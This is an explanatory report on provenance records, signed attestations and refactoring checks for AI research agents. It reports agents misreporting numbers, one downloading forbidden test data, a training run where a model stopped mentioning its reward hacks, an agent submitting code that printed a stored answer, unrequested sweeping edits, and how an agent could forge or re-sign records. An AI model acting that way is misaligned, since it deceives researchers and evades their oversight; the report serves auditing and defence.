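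The record is based on an *append-only* list of events, which means that software can add entries but cannot remove them. If an agent withdraws a result or revises a claim, the software adds an event for the change and keeps the earlier entry. A program works out the current state of the project, such as which candidates are still under consideration, from these events. Rejections are events too, so a discarded run stays in the record along with the rule that excluded it. The list also includes the instructions people give during the work, so a reader can see whether a later automated step undid a human correction.

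Yin and colleagues record the origin of a claim separately from the evidence for it. The sentence "our method raises the score to 63.2" may come from an earlier draft, which explains how it got into the report but is not evidence that it is true. A generic link between the sentence and the draft would make an unsupported claim look well documented. Each claim therefore has separate links to its evidence, which can specify the exact row and value the writer used.

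Their worked example concerns an agent that reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. Six entries are enough to expose the error:

1. The experiment log, with the location of its table of results and a *hash* of its contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes.
2. The draft report, also with a hash.
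3. The extraction of the claim from the draft, including the version of the program that extracted it.
4. The claim itself, linked to the row and value in the experiment log that should support it.
5. A check by a program that compares the claim with the log.
6. The verdict "unsupported", with the reason and both values.

A reviewer can find this claim by searching for those marked "unsupported", without reading the hundreds of model calls that led to the draft. If the agent corrects the sentence, the new claim gets its own check, and the failed one stays on the list. The verdict also includes the version of the checking program, so if the team later finds a bug in that version, they can identify every claim that needs rechecking.

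The checking in steps 5 and 6 is only as reliable as the program that does it, and checking numbers automatically is difficult. Even a perfect comparison would not catch selective reporting or overclaiming. The 63.2 would pass although it was the best of 40 attempts, and a sweeping conclusion could link correctly to the same row. The extraction step can also miss claims, which then go unchecked.

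Yin and colleagues present a design but have not tested it on reviewers. They suggest comparing how long people take to find unsupported claims in generated papers with and without these records. They also leave open how finely to divide the work. Recording every temporary file would make the important items hard to find, so they suggest identifiers and hashes for most files and detailed evidence links for selected claims.

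### Do structured records help people find errors?

The best evidence comes from *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research system built around its records and tests how well others can audit them. The system works in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. In each round, a directing agent sends queries to other agents that write code, analyse data or search the literature. After every query, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, intermediate results, running report and settings, plus a readable summary. It also commits the code and data to version control and labels each commit with its round and query. A reader can therefore see what the agents had been told and what was on the disk at any step.

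An *audit agent*, which takes no part in the research, can then search these records and answer questions about them. Its standard form has no tools for editing files. A second form can rerun analyses but writes its output to a separate folder.

In the first experiment, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report that DiscoveryAgent had written on classifying variable stars. They used a language model to corrupt 25 of them, for example by inflating an effect, changing a sample size or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol then marked each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers ran the same test on reports and records from Kosmos, a commercial AI scientist, and from a general coding agent working in a loop.

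They scored the auditor by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged claims that really were corrupted) and *recall* (the share of corrupted claims that the auditor flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The auditor achieved an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records, or about two mistakes per 50 claims, but only 0.268 with the report alone. Half the claims were corrupt, so the lower score means it found only about four to eight of the 25 corrupt ones. The report-only scores for Kosmos and the coding agent were similarly poor, at 0.135 and 0.315. Even a capable auditor evidently can't make up for missing records by reading more carefully, because a plausible wrong number looks the same on the page as a correct one.

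The comparison with the other two systems is better evidence about how to organise records than the comparison with having no records, because the other systems' auditors had records too. Those auditors did worse than the auditor of DiscoveryAgent's records, and the difference grew when Queen and colleagues substituted weaker auditing models.

Auditors seem to miss corrupted claims when the evidence is hard to find. In one Kosmos claim, the corruption changed the share of stars with a certain kind of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of including it. In the coding agent's report, the corruption removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this. The evidence was in the records but scattered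 across separate experiments. Such an omission would matter a great deal in the sycophancy report.

Structured records may help less in practice than they did in this test. Queen and colleagues designed both DiscoveryAgent and the test, and the three systems had done different research, so the claims differed between them. Independent language models rated how hard the corruptions were to find, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after adjusting for those ratings. A bigger limitation is that every corruption was added to the report after the research was over, so the original records still contained the right answer. An auditor could catch many such errors by comparing the final report with the agent's own running report. That comparison would not reveal a score that the agent had misread early on and copied into its running report.

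*AIPOCH Open-Science* also offers some evidence against the need for special formats. Its developers asked seven questions about their test session, and both their packages and an ordinary, well-documented folder contained the evidence for all seven. But the session was small and created for the test. A well-documented folder may be enough for one experiment, but readers have many more chances to pick up the wrong number in a project with 40 runs and several agents editing the same files.

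### Eight reviewers and a planted set of errors

In their second experiment, Queen and colleagues had agents write a paper about an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and used language models to plant 36 errors in it. They had already excluded errors that were too obvious or that nobody could reasonably find in the time available. Eight people, split at random into two groups of four, had an hour to look for mistakes. Both groups received the paper and the code, and one also received the checkpoints and an audit agent.

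| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The paper's abstract reports this as 14 times as many valid errors, but the first group had only one match, and a second would have halved the ratio. Some of the unmatched findings may also have been real faults that the agents had introduced themselves, which the scoring did not credit.

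The study does not isolate the value of the records either, because the second group had both better records and an AI assistant, while the first group was not allowed to use any AI tools. A third group with the code and an ordinary coding agent would have helped separate the two effects. Even in the second group, the average participant found only about one planted error in ten. A short audit can find important problems, but many may remain even if it finds none.

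Queen and colleagues also describe errors found through the records. In a genetics project, an audit showed that the agent had identified gene families by the first letters of the genes' names, so it counted every gene beginning with "CD" as related. This made the conclusion of that round unreliable.

In the protein project, the agent was told not to use the held-out test data. An audit agent noticed that the project agent was relying on stored predictions, traced these to a download of the test data and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the project to its state at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, tightened file restrictions and resumed from round 6. Further audits found no more access to the test data.

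Without checkpoints, they would probably have had to discard the whole project or argue about how much of it the download had affected. The sycophancy team would face the same choice if an agent had looked at the final test questions at some unknown point during the 40 runs. But the records did not prevent the download, and someone still had to ask about the stored predictions.

### An agent's reasons may not be the real ones

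One of the example searches in *PROV-AGENT* retrieves a model's response to find the reasoning behind its decision. This assumes that the response reflects why the model acted. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often helps readers follow what the model did, but it can leave out the consideration that led to the decision.

Google reported evidence of this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model that Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. As training went on, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention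 rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures from it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The rates may not apply to research agents, since they come from one small run under unusual pressure. Still, about one hack in nine went unmentioned even at the start.

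Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence when it contains an admission than when it doesn't. The team should take it seriously if an agent writes that it is choosing configuration 17 because of its score on the final test questions. But if the agent writes only that configuration 17 "trained more stably", the score may still have played a part. Training agents to give more acceptable reasons wouldn't fix this, because it would recreate the pressure in Google's run.

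Reasons are still worth keeping, provided the record treats them as statements the agent made at a certain time. The team can then test them against other entries. If the agent says it dropped run 22 because "training looked unstable", a checker can look at that run's training curve and see whether the agent kept runs with equally uneven curves. The checker can also see whether the agent gave the reason before the run had a score, since only a reason given afterwards could be an excuse for the score. Both checks work without knowing what the agent was really responding to.

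### What to record outside the agent's reach

The agent should not be the only source for facts that could show its report is wrong. The software that launches runs, opens files and calls the model can record most of these facts as they happen, somewhere the agent has no permission to write. For the sycophancy project, a useful record would contain the following.

| What to record | What should write it | What it helps to catch |
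| --- | --- | --- |
| Start, end and outcome of every run, including crashes and cancellations | The program that launches runs | Invented results and missing runs |
| Hash of the code as it ran, including edits not yet committed | The program that launches runs | A method that differs from its description |
| Settings, seed, starting model, software versions and hardware | The program that launches runs | Unequal treatment of the method and the baseline |
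| Hash of every data file opened, and the source of every download | The file system and network controls | Test-data leakage |
| Each score, with the model, questions and marking program behind it | The scoring program | Misattributed numbers and changes in marking |
| The agent's model version, prompts, responses and tool calls, with times | The software that connects the agent to its model and tools | Undisclosed choices and reasons given after the fact |
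| Human instructions and approvals, with the version they refer to | The interface people use to direct the agent | Overridden corrections and outdated reviews |

Where the recording takes place matters as much as what is recorded. PROV-AGENT records the use of tools that programmers have marked, but an agent that can type its own commands may be able to start a training run without using any of those tools. Having the computer that runs the job do the recording catches more of these runs. Someone with enough access could still alter the record later, which is a problem that signatures and other tamper evidence are meant to address.

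Only the agent can supply its plan, its reasons for a decision and the evidence it thinks supports a claim. These should go into the same record, labeled as coming from the agent, and the system should save each version when the agent writes it. If the agent first planned to report the average of three seeds and later reported the best one, the team can then see the original plan and when it changed.

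## Attestation: showing that the record has not been altered

A provenance record is no use if people can change it without being noticed. If an agent can open the file that contains the score of 63.2 and type 65.2, every link from the report back to the run will still look valid. Software developers have the same problem with the programs they distribute, and a research team can borrow most of their tools.

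Someone who installs a program usually receives a file that a distant machine assembled from source code and other people's components. The user can't tell from the file which source went into it, who built it or what parts it contains. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of what can go wrong. Attackers broke into the system that built CCleaner, a computer-cleanup tool, and users downloaded the sabotaged version more than 2 million times. Other attackers broke into a web server and sent visitors to an altered copy of the Linux Mint operating system. The fingerprints on the website didn't match that copy, but no one was required to compare them.

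### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash serves as a fingerprint for a file. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But someone who can edit the file can often edit the list of hashes too.

A *digital signature* can show whether a record has been altered since it was signed. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the record to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. Changing one character of the record makes the check fail, and only someone with the private key can produce a new signature that passes.

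An *attestation* is a signed statement that a named party carried out a named step on items identified by hash. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes a *subject* that identifies the files, a *predicate* that contains the claims about them, and an *envelope* around both that carries the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true.

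### Checking a whole chain of steps

Signing each step does not stop someone from swapping a file between steps. The in-toto framework, which checks the whole chain, guards against this with two kinds of signed document. The project's owner signs a *layout*, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and rules about files. Whoever performs a step then signs a *link*, which records the command, the input files (*materials*) and the output files (*products*).

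In an example from the in-toto (2023) specification, Alice, who owns the project, wants Diana to write a script and Bob to package it for Carl. Carl's installer checks that Alice signed the layout, that Diana and Bob each signed for their step, and that the script Bob packaged has the same hash as the one Diana wrote. If Bob or a faulty packaging program altered the script, Carl will find out.

A layout can also require several parties to perform the same step and agree on the result. A research team could use this to have two machines mark the same answers.

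According to in-toto's *Getting started*, the tool that records a step includes only the files that the user specifies, so any other file that the command opens isn't recorded. The rules permit any file that they don't forbid, so the guide recommends ending most lists of rules with one that disallows everything else.

### How hard the record is to forge

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades how well an organisation protects its code and its *builds*, the processes that turn source code into finished programs. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), is the current specification. It has a build track and a source track, and tracks for build environments and dependencies are still in development. The table summarises the levels in SLSA's *Build* and *Source*.

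| Level | Build track | Source track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A record of the build exists, but it is trivial to forge | The code is in version control |
| 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the record | The history is permanent, and the system issues a record for each revision |
| 3 | The service keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules |
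| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

Level 2 of the source track already helps with agents, because it stops anyone from rewriting a branch's history. Without that protection, an agent that tidies up a project by replacing old commits could remove the code that produced a result.

SLSA defines a standard predicate for describing a build, and in-toto can check a set of attestations that use this predicate against a layout.

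Signing used to require guarding a private key for years. With Sigstore, a signer proves their identity by logging in to an email or service account and receives a short-lived certificate. The software signs the file once, discards the private key, and then records the file's hash, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public append-only log.

Somebody who monitors the log can spot misuse, though the log can't prevent it. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that one of the company's projects moved to the log's second version to look for signatures made in its name that none of its releases had produced. Entries in that version have no timestamps of their own, so a team that wants to prove it finalized the test questions before a run also needs a separate timestamp service.

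With *reproducible builds*, several parties build the same source independently and compare the results, so nobody has to trust a single builder. In machine learning this works well for marking, since a fixed marking program should always give the same answers the same scores. It works less well for training, where graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and produce a slightly different model from the same code, data and seed.

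Public machine-learning projects often can't be rerun with matching results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, tried to rerun 40 steps from such projects without network access, each twice on the old code and once on the new. Only three steps completed all three runs and gave matching outputs when the old code was repeated. Another four gave different outputs on identical code, and most of the rest failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors.

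A *software bill of materials* is a list of a program's components. The developer ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that a version for AI can also list the training datasets and the models that a new model builds on. If someone finds a fault in a library, the team can search these lists for every affected experiment. The list is only an inventory, so the team still needs provenance to know what each component did.

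### One attestation from the sycophancy experiment

The same tools can cover a chain from code to figure. The PROV graph in the previous section already links most of the items in that chain, and attestations add a signature to each step.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Who may sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save the code | The agent's edits | A commit | The version-control server |
| Build the environment | The commit's list of packages | A fixed copy of the software | The build service |
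| Prepare the dataset | Raw conversations and preparation code | Version 3 of the conversations | The data service |
| Train | The three items above, the starting model and the settings | Model 17 | The program that launches runs |
| Test | Model 17 and the final test questions | Answer file 17 | The program that launches runs |
| Mark | Answer file 17 and the marking program | Metrics file 17 | The scoring service |
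| Plot | The metrics files and plotting code | The figure in the report | The plotting service |

The attestation for the marking step could look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened). The field names come from in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which leaves the contents of the predicate to whoever defines the predicate's format.

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| `_type` | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
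| `subject`, name | metrics-17.json |
| `subject`, digest | SHA-256: 9f2c…e41a |
| `predicateType` | The team's format for marking steps, version 1 |
| `predicate`, step | Marking 17 |
| `predicate`, materials | Answer file 17 (41d7…), marking program (7be1…), environment (c03a…) |
| `predicate`, command | Mark answer file 17 and write metrics-17.json |
| `predicate`, times | Start 14:02, end 14:05 |
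| `predicate`, outcome | Finished without an error |
| Signature, in the envelope | Made with the scoring service's key |

If an agent changes 63.2 to 65.2 in the metrics file after the run, a checker that computes the file's hash will find that it no longer matches the digest in the attestation. The signature is still valid because the attestation itself hasn't changed, so a checker that verifies only the signature would miss the edit.

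If the agent also puts the new hash into the attestation, the signature check fails. If it writes a fresh attestation and signs it with a different key, the file matches the attestation and the signature is valid, but the layout doesn't permit that key to sign for marking. If it draws the figure from the edited file and then restores the original, the hash recorded in the plotting step won't match the one from the marking step.

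Verification also fails after an innocent edit. If an agent rounds 63.24 to 63.2 to tidy the file, the file's hash changes, so the team should do any rounding in a step that has its own attestation.

Swapping one genuine file for another is harder to catch. in-toto matches subjects only by their hashes, so if the report presents metrics file 23 as the result of configuration 17, the file still has a valid attestation. Someone would find the error only by comparing the run named in the attestation with the run named in the report. Agents misattribute numbers often enough that signatures alone would leave much of the known problem unsolved.

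### Why the agent should not hold the key

If the agent can use the scoring service's key, it can edit the metrics file, write a matching attestation and sign it, and every check will pass. The key therefore has to belong to the system that executes the step. SLSA requires this at build level 3, where user-defined steps must have no access to the signing secret. In the sycophancy project, the training script the agent wrote is one of those steps. The script may be able to read any file on its machine, so the key is safer on a separate service, which should compute the hashes itself rather than accept them from the script.

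Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested what happens when a checker ignores the signer's identity. They built a *gate*, a check that work must pass before moving to the next step, and tried nine manipulations or faults on three versions of it.

| Gate | What it checks | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts the scheduler | Whether every scheduled check passed | 1 of 9 |
| Verifies signatures | Whether each required result has a signed pass and the release names the current policy | 3 of 9 |
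| Full | Also who signed, for which inputs, in what setting and how recently | 8 of 9 |

The gate that verified only signatures caught a failing privacy result that someone had changed to a pass after signing. It accepted a robustness result that the model's own developers had signed, because their signature was genuine. The full gate rejected that result because the policy did not authorise the developers' key for the test. This shows that a team needs to decide in advance whose signature counts for each step. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla chose the manipulations themselves, so eight out of nine does not estimate what share of real problems such a gate would stop.

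The checking takes very little time. On a laptop, the full gate nearly always verified nine results in under half a millisecond and 1,000 in under 50 milliseconds.

Agents and signers still need to be kept apart when keys are short-lived. Sigstore's *Security model* treats a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity, so an agent working in a researcher's logged-in session may be able to obtain a token and sign as that researcher.

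An agent can write a bad program even when the key is well protected. Fei and colleagues' agent submitted code that printed a stored answer by default. An execution system could correctly attest that this code ran at a certain commit and produced a certain file, but someone would still have to read the code to see that the answer was stored.

### When the author and the reviewer are both agents

*Two-party review* means that nobody can change the code alone. SLSA's source level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to each change, and the specification defines a trusted person as a human. A *trusted robot* is a separate category for automation that an organisation authorises for specific tasks and that no single person can influence. An organisation may exempt a trusted robot from the review, for example so that it can apply routine updates, but the robot still doesn't count as a reviewer.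 If one agent writes the sycophancy marking code and another approves it, no trusted person has agreed to the change, so it doesn't reach level 4.

A language model also fits poorly into the robot category, because whoever writes the reviewing agent's prompt can influence its verdict, and a comment in the code under review might too.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) offers a workable rule from a project under formal quality-assurance requirements. The person directing an agent counts as the author of whatever it produces, and someone else must verify the work. A researcher who uses one agent to write a change and another to review it, then approves it, therefore counts as only one party, and a second person must still verify the change. The team can still attest to the agent's review, including the model version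 and prompt, as long as nobody counts it as a human approval.

The same project kept session logs with its commits and found that AI-written summaries of those logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. A team should therefore hash and sign the full log as well as the summary.

None of this works unless the history shows which changes came from agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual ways of marking them. Many agents add a co-author line to the commit message, a few appear as the author, and some leave no mark. Marking is common. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found 48,563 marked commits in 1,219 repositories.

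But most of the agents' work can go unmarked. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which describes a project to produce a computer-checked proof, reports that language models generated all 2,778 commits but only 788 (28.4%) named an agent. The others appeared under human names. Agents running in people's own terminals at first used the computers' default credentials, and the team gave them their own accounts only later. *Agent or Human?* (2026) accordingly treats the number of marked commits as a lower bound and urges toolmakers to record authorship when a commit is made, because later detection can't recover a mark that someone has removed.

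A co-author line is also text that anyone can type. To make attribution reliable, a team can give each agent its own account and key, and have the version-control server reject unsigned commits.

### What laboratories can use now

Some organizations already sign finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a bundle and covers the list with one signature. The bundle can include datasets and settings as well as the model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two sites for sharing models, have integrated the format. The signature lets a user confirm who published the files and that they arrived unchanged. It doesn't show how the model was trained, and in mid-2025 the format's developers were still planning to add details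 such as the sources of the training data.

The basic tools for software attestation are also in use. By 2019, companies were using in-toto to protect more than 8,000 cloud deployments. Its newer attestation format has a stable version, although the project describes the framework as still under development.

Attesting a whole training process is mostly at the stage of prototypes and proposals. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a prototype that combines public logs with trusted hardware, meaning processors that can protect a computation and vouch for the software running it. They tried it on two example pipelines. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a training attestation should contain:

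- the data, with versions and sampling rules;
- the training code, configuration and commit;
- the software environment;
- the training settings and seeds;
- the type of processor and its software;
- the start and end times, with hashes of the logs and outputs.

The position paper proposes holding back any model that arrives without enough evidence. It includes a plan for an evaluation and has no results yet, but a team could adopt the list today using existing signing tools.

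### Packages that do not exist

Agents add a problem that these tools were not designed for. Language models sometimes write code that depends on a package nobody has published. If an attacker notices the invented name and registers it, the next agent to install that package will run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five frontier models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In a test of 2024 models, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the best models have improved little. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could work out which ones to register. Only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, although at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had already hosted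 malware.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages in 0 to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40 to 73% of tasks written to tempt them into doing so.

An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package will get an error and can correct itself, but if the name exists, the agent may install a malicious package. Raj and Sahu's detector therefore checks that a package is in the public registry, then uses its name and registry details to assess whether it is suspicious. A stricter and simpler rule for the sycophancy project would be to let agents install only packages from an approved list with fixed hashes, and to have a person approve additions. Without such a rule, an agent could install a malicious package, the bill of materials would list it correctly, and the environment's attestation would still be valid.

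### Valid signatures on unsound work

In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. The person who planted it had contributed to the project for about two years and had become a maintainer with the authority to publish releases, so a check of the harmful releases' origin would have passed. Part of the attack was only in the packaged release, and comparing it with the public source code could have exposed that part. The rest was in the project's repository, disguised as test files.

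Research agents can produce the same combination of trusted origin and unsound content without bad intentions. The in-toto specification explicitly excludes protection against someone who follows every step but introduces a flaw by accident. Even if the execution system signed the commit, the dataset, the run and the metrics file, the sycophancy test would still reward a model that never changes its answer. The signatures on run 17 would also provide no information about the other 39 runs.

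Incomplete records cause a less obvious failure. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's full gate missed only one fault, a change to an undeclared input. Because the hashes of all the declared inputs were unchanged, the gate accepted an old fairness result that no longer applied.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 38,083 commits from 714 public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that saves time by rerunning a step only when its declared inputs change. In 3.3% of commits, the tool would have reused at least one result even though the code or settings behind it had changed, and 31% of projects had this problem at least once. Evaluation steps were the most prone to this problem. The researchers read 40 cases by hand and confirmed an undeclared input in 36, but judged that the change plausibly affected the output in only 14.

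One case comes from the office that values homes for tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, someone changed a line in the script that evaluates the valuations, replacing a maximum for the estimates with a minimum. The project had not declared the script as an input, so the tool would have kept the old evaluation. The analysis found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers declared their scripts that August, and in none of the 141 after.

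This mistake could easily happen in the sycophancy project. Suppose the marking program imports its list of phrases that count as giving in from a second code file, which nobody has declared. An agent removes "you may be right" from the list, so models marked after that score higher, while the baseline keeps the 60.0 it got before the change. Every hash and signature still passes, and the new method appears to have gained three points.

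A program can find most such inputs by following the imports in the code. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla added imported files to the declarations, the share of commits with outdated results fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, and the share of steps that needed rerunning rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Following imports would catch the change to the phrase list in a code file, but could miss it if the team kept the list in a settings file.

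## Refactoring: checking that changed code still runs the same experiment

Provenance and signatures can show which version of the code produced the 63.2, but not whether last week's version would have produced the same number. To find that out, someone has to run both versions and compare the results.

### Deciding what must stay the same

A *behaviour-preserving change* is an edit that doesn't alter any output that matters. The team can apply this definition only after writing down which outputs matter. For the sycophancy project, the list might include the conversations in each training batch, the exact text the model receives, the settings, the mark for each answer and the final score. It would probably leave out running time and memory use, since the refactor may be meant to improve them.

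Whether an edit preserves behaviour depends on which outputs are on the list. Suppose an agent installs a faster data loader that presents the same conversations in a different order. The average score over many seeds will probably stay the same, but nobody will be able to rebuild model 17 exactly. The team should therefore also state how closely each output has to match the original. It might require identical marks for identical answers, but allow the average score to move by up to one point.

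In ordinary software, the project's tests serve as such a list, and developers usually accept a refactor if the tests still pass. Research code often has few tests, and because training is random, the old and new outputs can differ even when nothing is wrong. Faults also tend to shift a score instead of stopping the program. Because nobody knows in advance what the sycophancy score should be, a wrong score is harder to spot than an online shop charging a customer twice. The same difficulty arises in the libraries that researchers build on. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that silent bugs have no universal test of correctness, so testers must design one for each use.

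Small collections of real bugs suggest that testing only the model misses most silent errors. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 reproduced problems from programs that use PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Thirteen raised an error, six turned out to be questions and nine were silent bugs. Six of the nine were in the code around the model, where a tool that tests only the model can't find them. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, so the model learned from mismatched pairs. In a second collection, such a tool would miss 15 of 18 silent training errors.

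### Changes that do not stop the program

In training code, a *chat template* turns a conversation into a single text with markers showing where each speaker begins. The *loss* is the measure of error that training reduces, and *loss masking* leaves chosen words out of it. Teams usually mask the user's words so that the model learns to produce only the assistant's replies.

The examples in this table are invented. In each case the program would finish normally and report a score.

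| What changes | How a refactor could change it | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data split | The new code divides the questions afresh but still tests on the old test file | The model trains on some test questions, and the score rises |
| Data order | The new loader sorts conversations by length to save time | The model sees all the long disputes last, and the score may move either way |
| Chat template | The new library adds an opening instruction to every conversation, but only during testing | The test uses a format that the model did not see in training |
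| Loss masking | The new code no longer masks the user's words | The model also learns to write objections |
| Default settings | The new library gradually lowers the learning rate (the size of each training step) unless told otherwise | Training changes the model less, and the gain shrinks |
| Answer parsing | The new marking program reads the first number in a reply, where the old one read the last | "You suggest 8, but the answer is 7" counts as giving in |
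| Number precision | The new code stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 | Rounding tips some close choices between words, and a few answers change |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation, letter case or the order of examples shifted language models' scores substantially, although the meaning stayed the same.

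Library updates can also introduce faults that nobody on the team wrote. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored worse on standard benchmarks. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checking tool that found three new silent bugs, all confirmed by NVIDIA, in the latest stable releases of two libraries for large-scale training.

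### How often agents change behaviour

Coding agents refactor often and don't always say so. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in 1,613 Java projects. In 26.1% of the commits, the agent said it was refactoring and did so. But 36.6% of all the refactorings were in the remaining commits, whose messages didn't mention refactoring. A researcher who relies on commit messages to decide what needs rechecking would miss these. The agents made a similar mix of edits to human developers, but renamed variables more often.

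Agents also refactor code without being asked, but less often than people do. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found unrequested refactoring in 21.4% of 3,691 agent patches for bugs and feature requests, compared with 36.7% of the human patches for the same issues. Patches with such refactoring were less likely to compile, but the study found no significant link between the refactoring and whether a patch solved the problem. In one extreme case, an agent asked to remove three lines of unused code changed 16,881 lines in 89 files.

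Four studies from 2026 tested whether refactored code still worked as before:

- Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to simplify or speed up small Python programs. They then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs.
- Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent tidy 24,620 solutions to programming contests without seeing the tests.
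- Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, gave agents detailed instructions for 100 large refactorings that people had already carried out in open-source projects. The human versions changed 92 files on average.
- Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, set 70 refactoring tasks in real projects, ran the existing tests before and after, and added hidden tests.

| Study | Models | Refactorings that failed the check |
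| --- | --- | --- |
| Dristi and Dwyer | Six models, including GPT-4o | 19% to 35%, depending on the model |
| Hagatulah and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 38% in C++, 23% in Java, 18% in Python |
| Thillen and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 24%, 57% and 53% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Eight models | 20% to 40%, depending on the model |

These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because many of the failures would be obvious. Some of the contest programs, for example, no longer compiled. Refactorings that change behaviour and still pass the tests are more worrying. Dristi and Dwyer found 202 of these among 933 refactorings that changed behaviour (about 22%), which is nearly 6% of all the refactorings they analysed. Having more tests didn't help much, since the tests missed a similar share of the changes in a set of programs with about 21 tests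 each as in a set with three. Passing the tests is therefore only what *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) calls "evidence of tested behavior".

Counting failed tests rather than bad refactors can make the problem look much smaller, because a bad refactor may fail only one test out of many. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable, and 1,070 of 59,489 unit tests (1.8%) failed. The researchers often couldn't run the old tests directly because the model had renamed the methods that the tests called.

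How an agent edits seems to matter more than how often it runs the tests. Thillen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made targeted changes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran blanket search-and-replace commands and broke more code, even though it ran the tests more often. The kind of refactoring matters too. When Hagatulah and colleagues gave their agent a tool that reported design problems, it did less renaming and split up more functions, and the share of programs that passed fell by 2.3 to 8.6 percentage points.

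Agents also leave refactors unfinished. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 170 multi-file refactorings, and the best model completed 41.2%. Agents often edited the central files correctly but missed other places that needed the same change. In the sycophancy project, an agent might update the chat template in the training script but forget the copy in the test script, and both scripts would still run.

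Agents can also remove checks that would expose a silent fault. *REFINE* (2026) reports that only 57.1% of refactorings by each model it tested kept all the critical statements that make a program fail when a condition isn't met. If an agent deletes, as clutter, the line that stops a training script when the numbers of inputs and labels differ, the next mismatch may go unnoticed.

Human approval is weak evidence that a refactor is safe. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looks at 438 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). Developers accepted 73.5% of them, including 129 that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags questionable code. Most such warnings don't mean that behaviour has changed, but they were easier to find than a changed loss mask would be.

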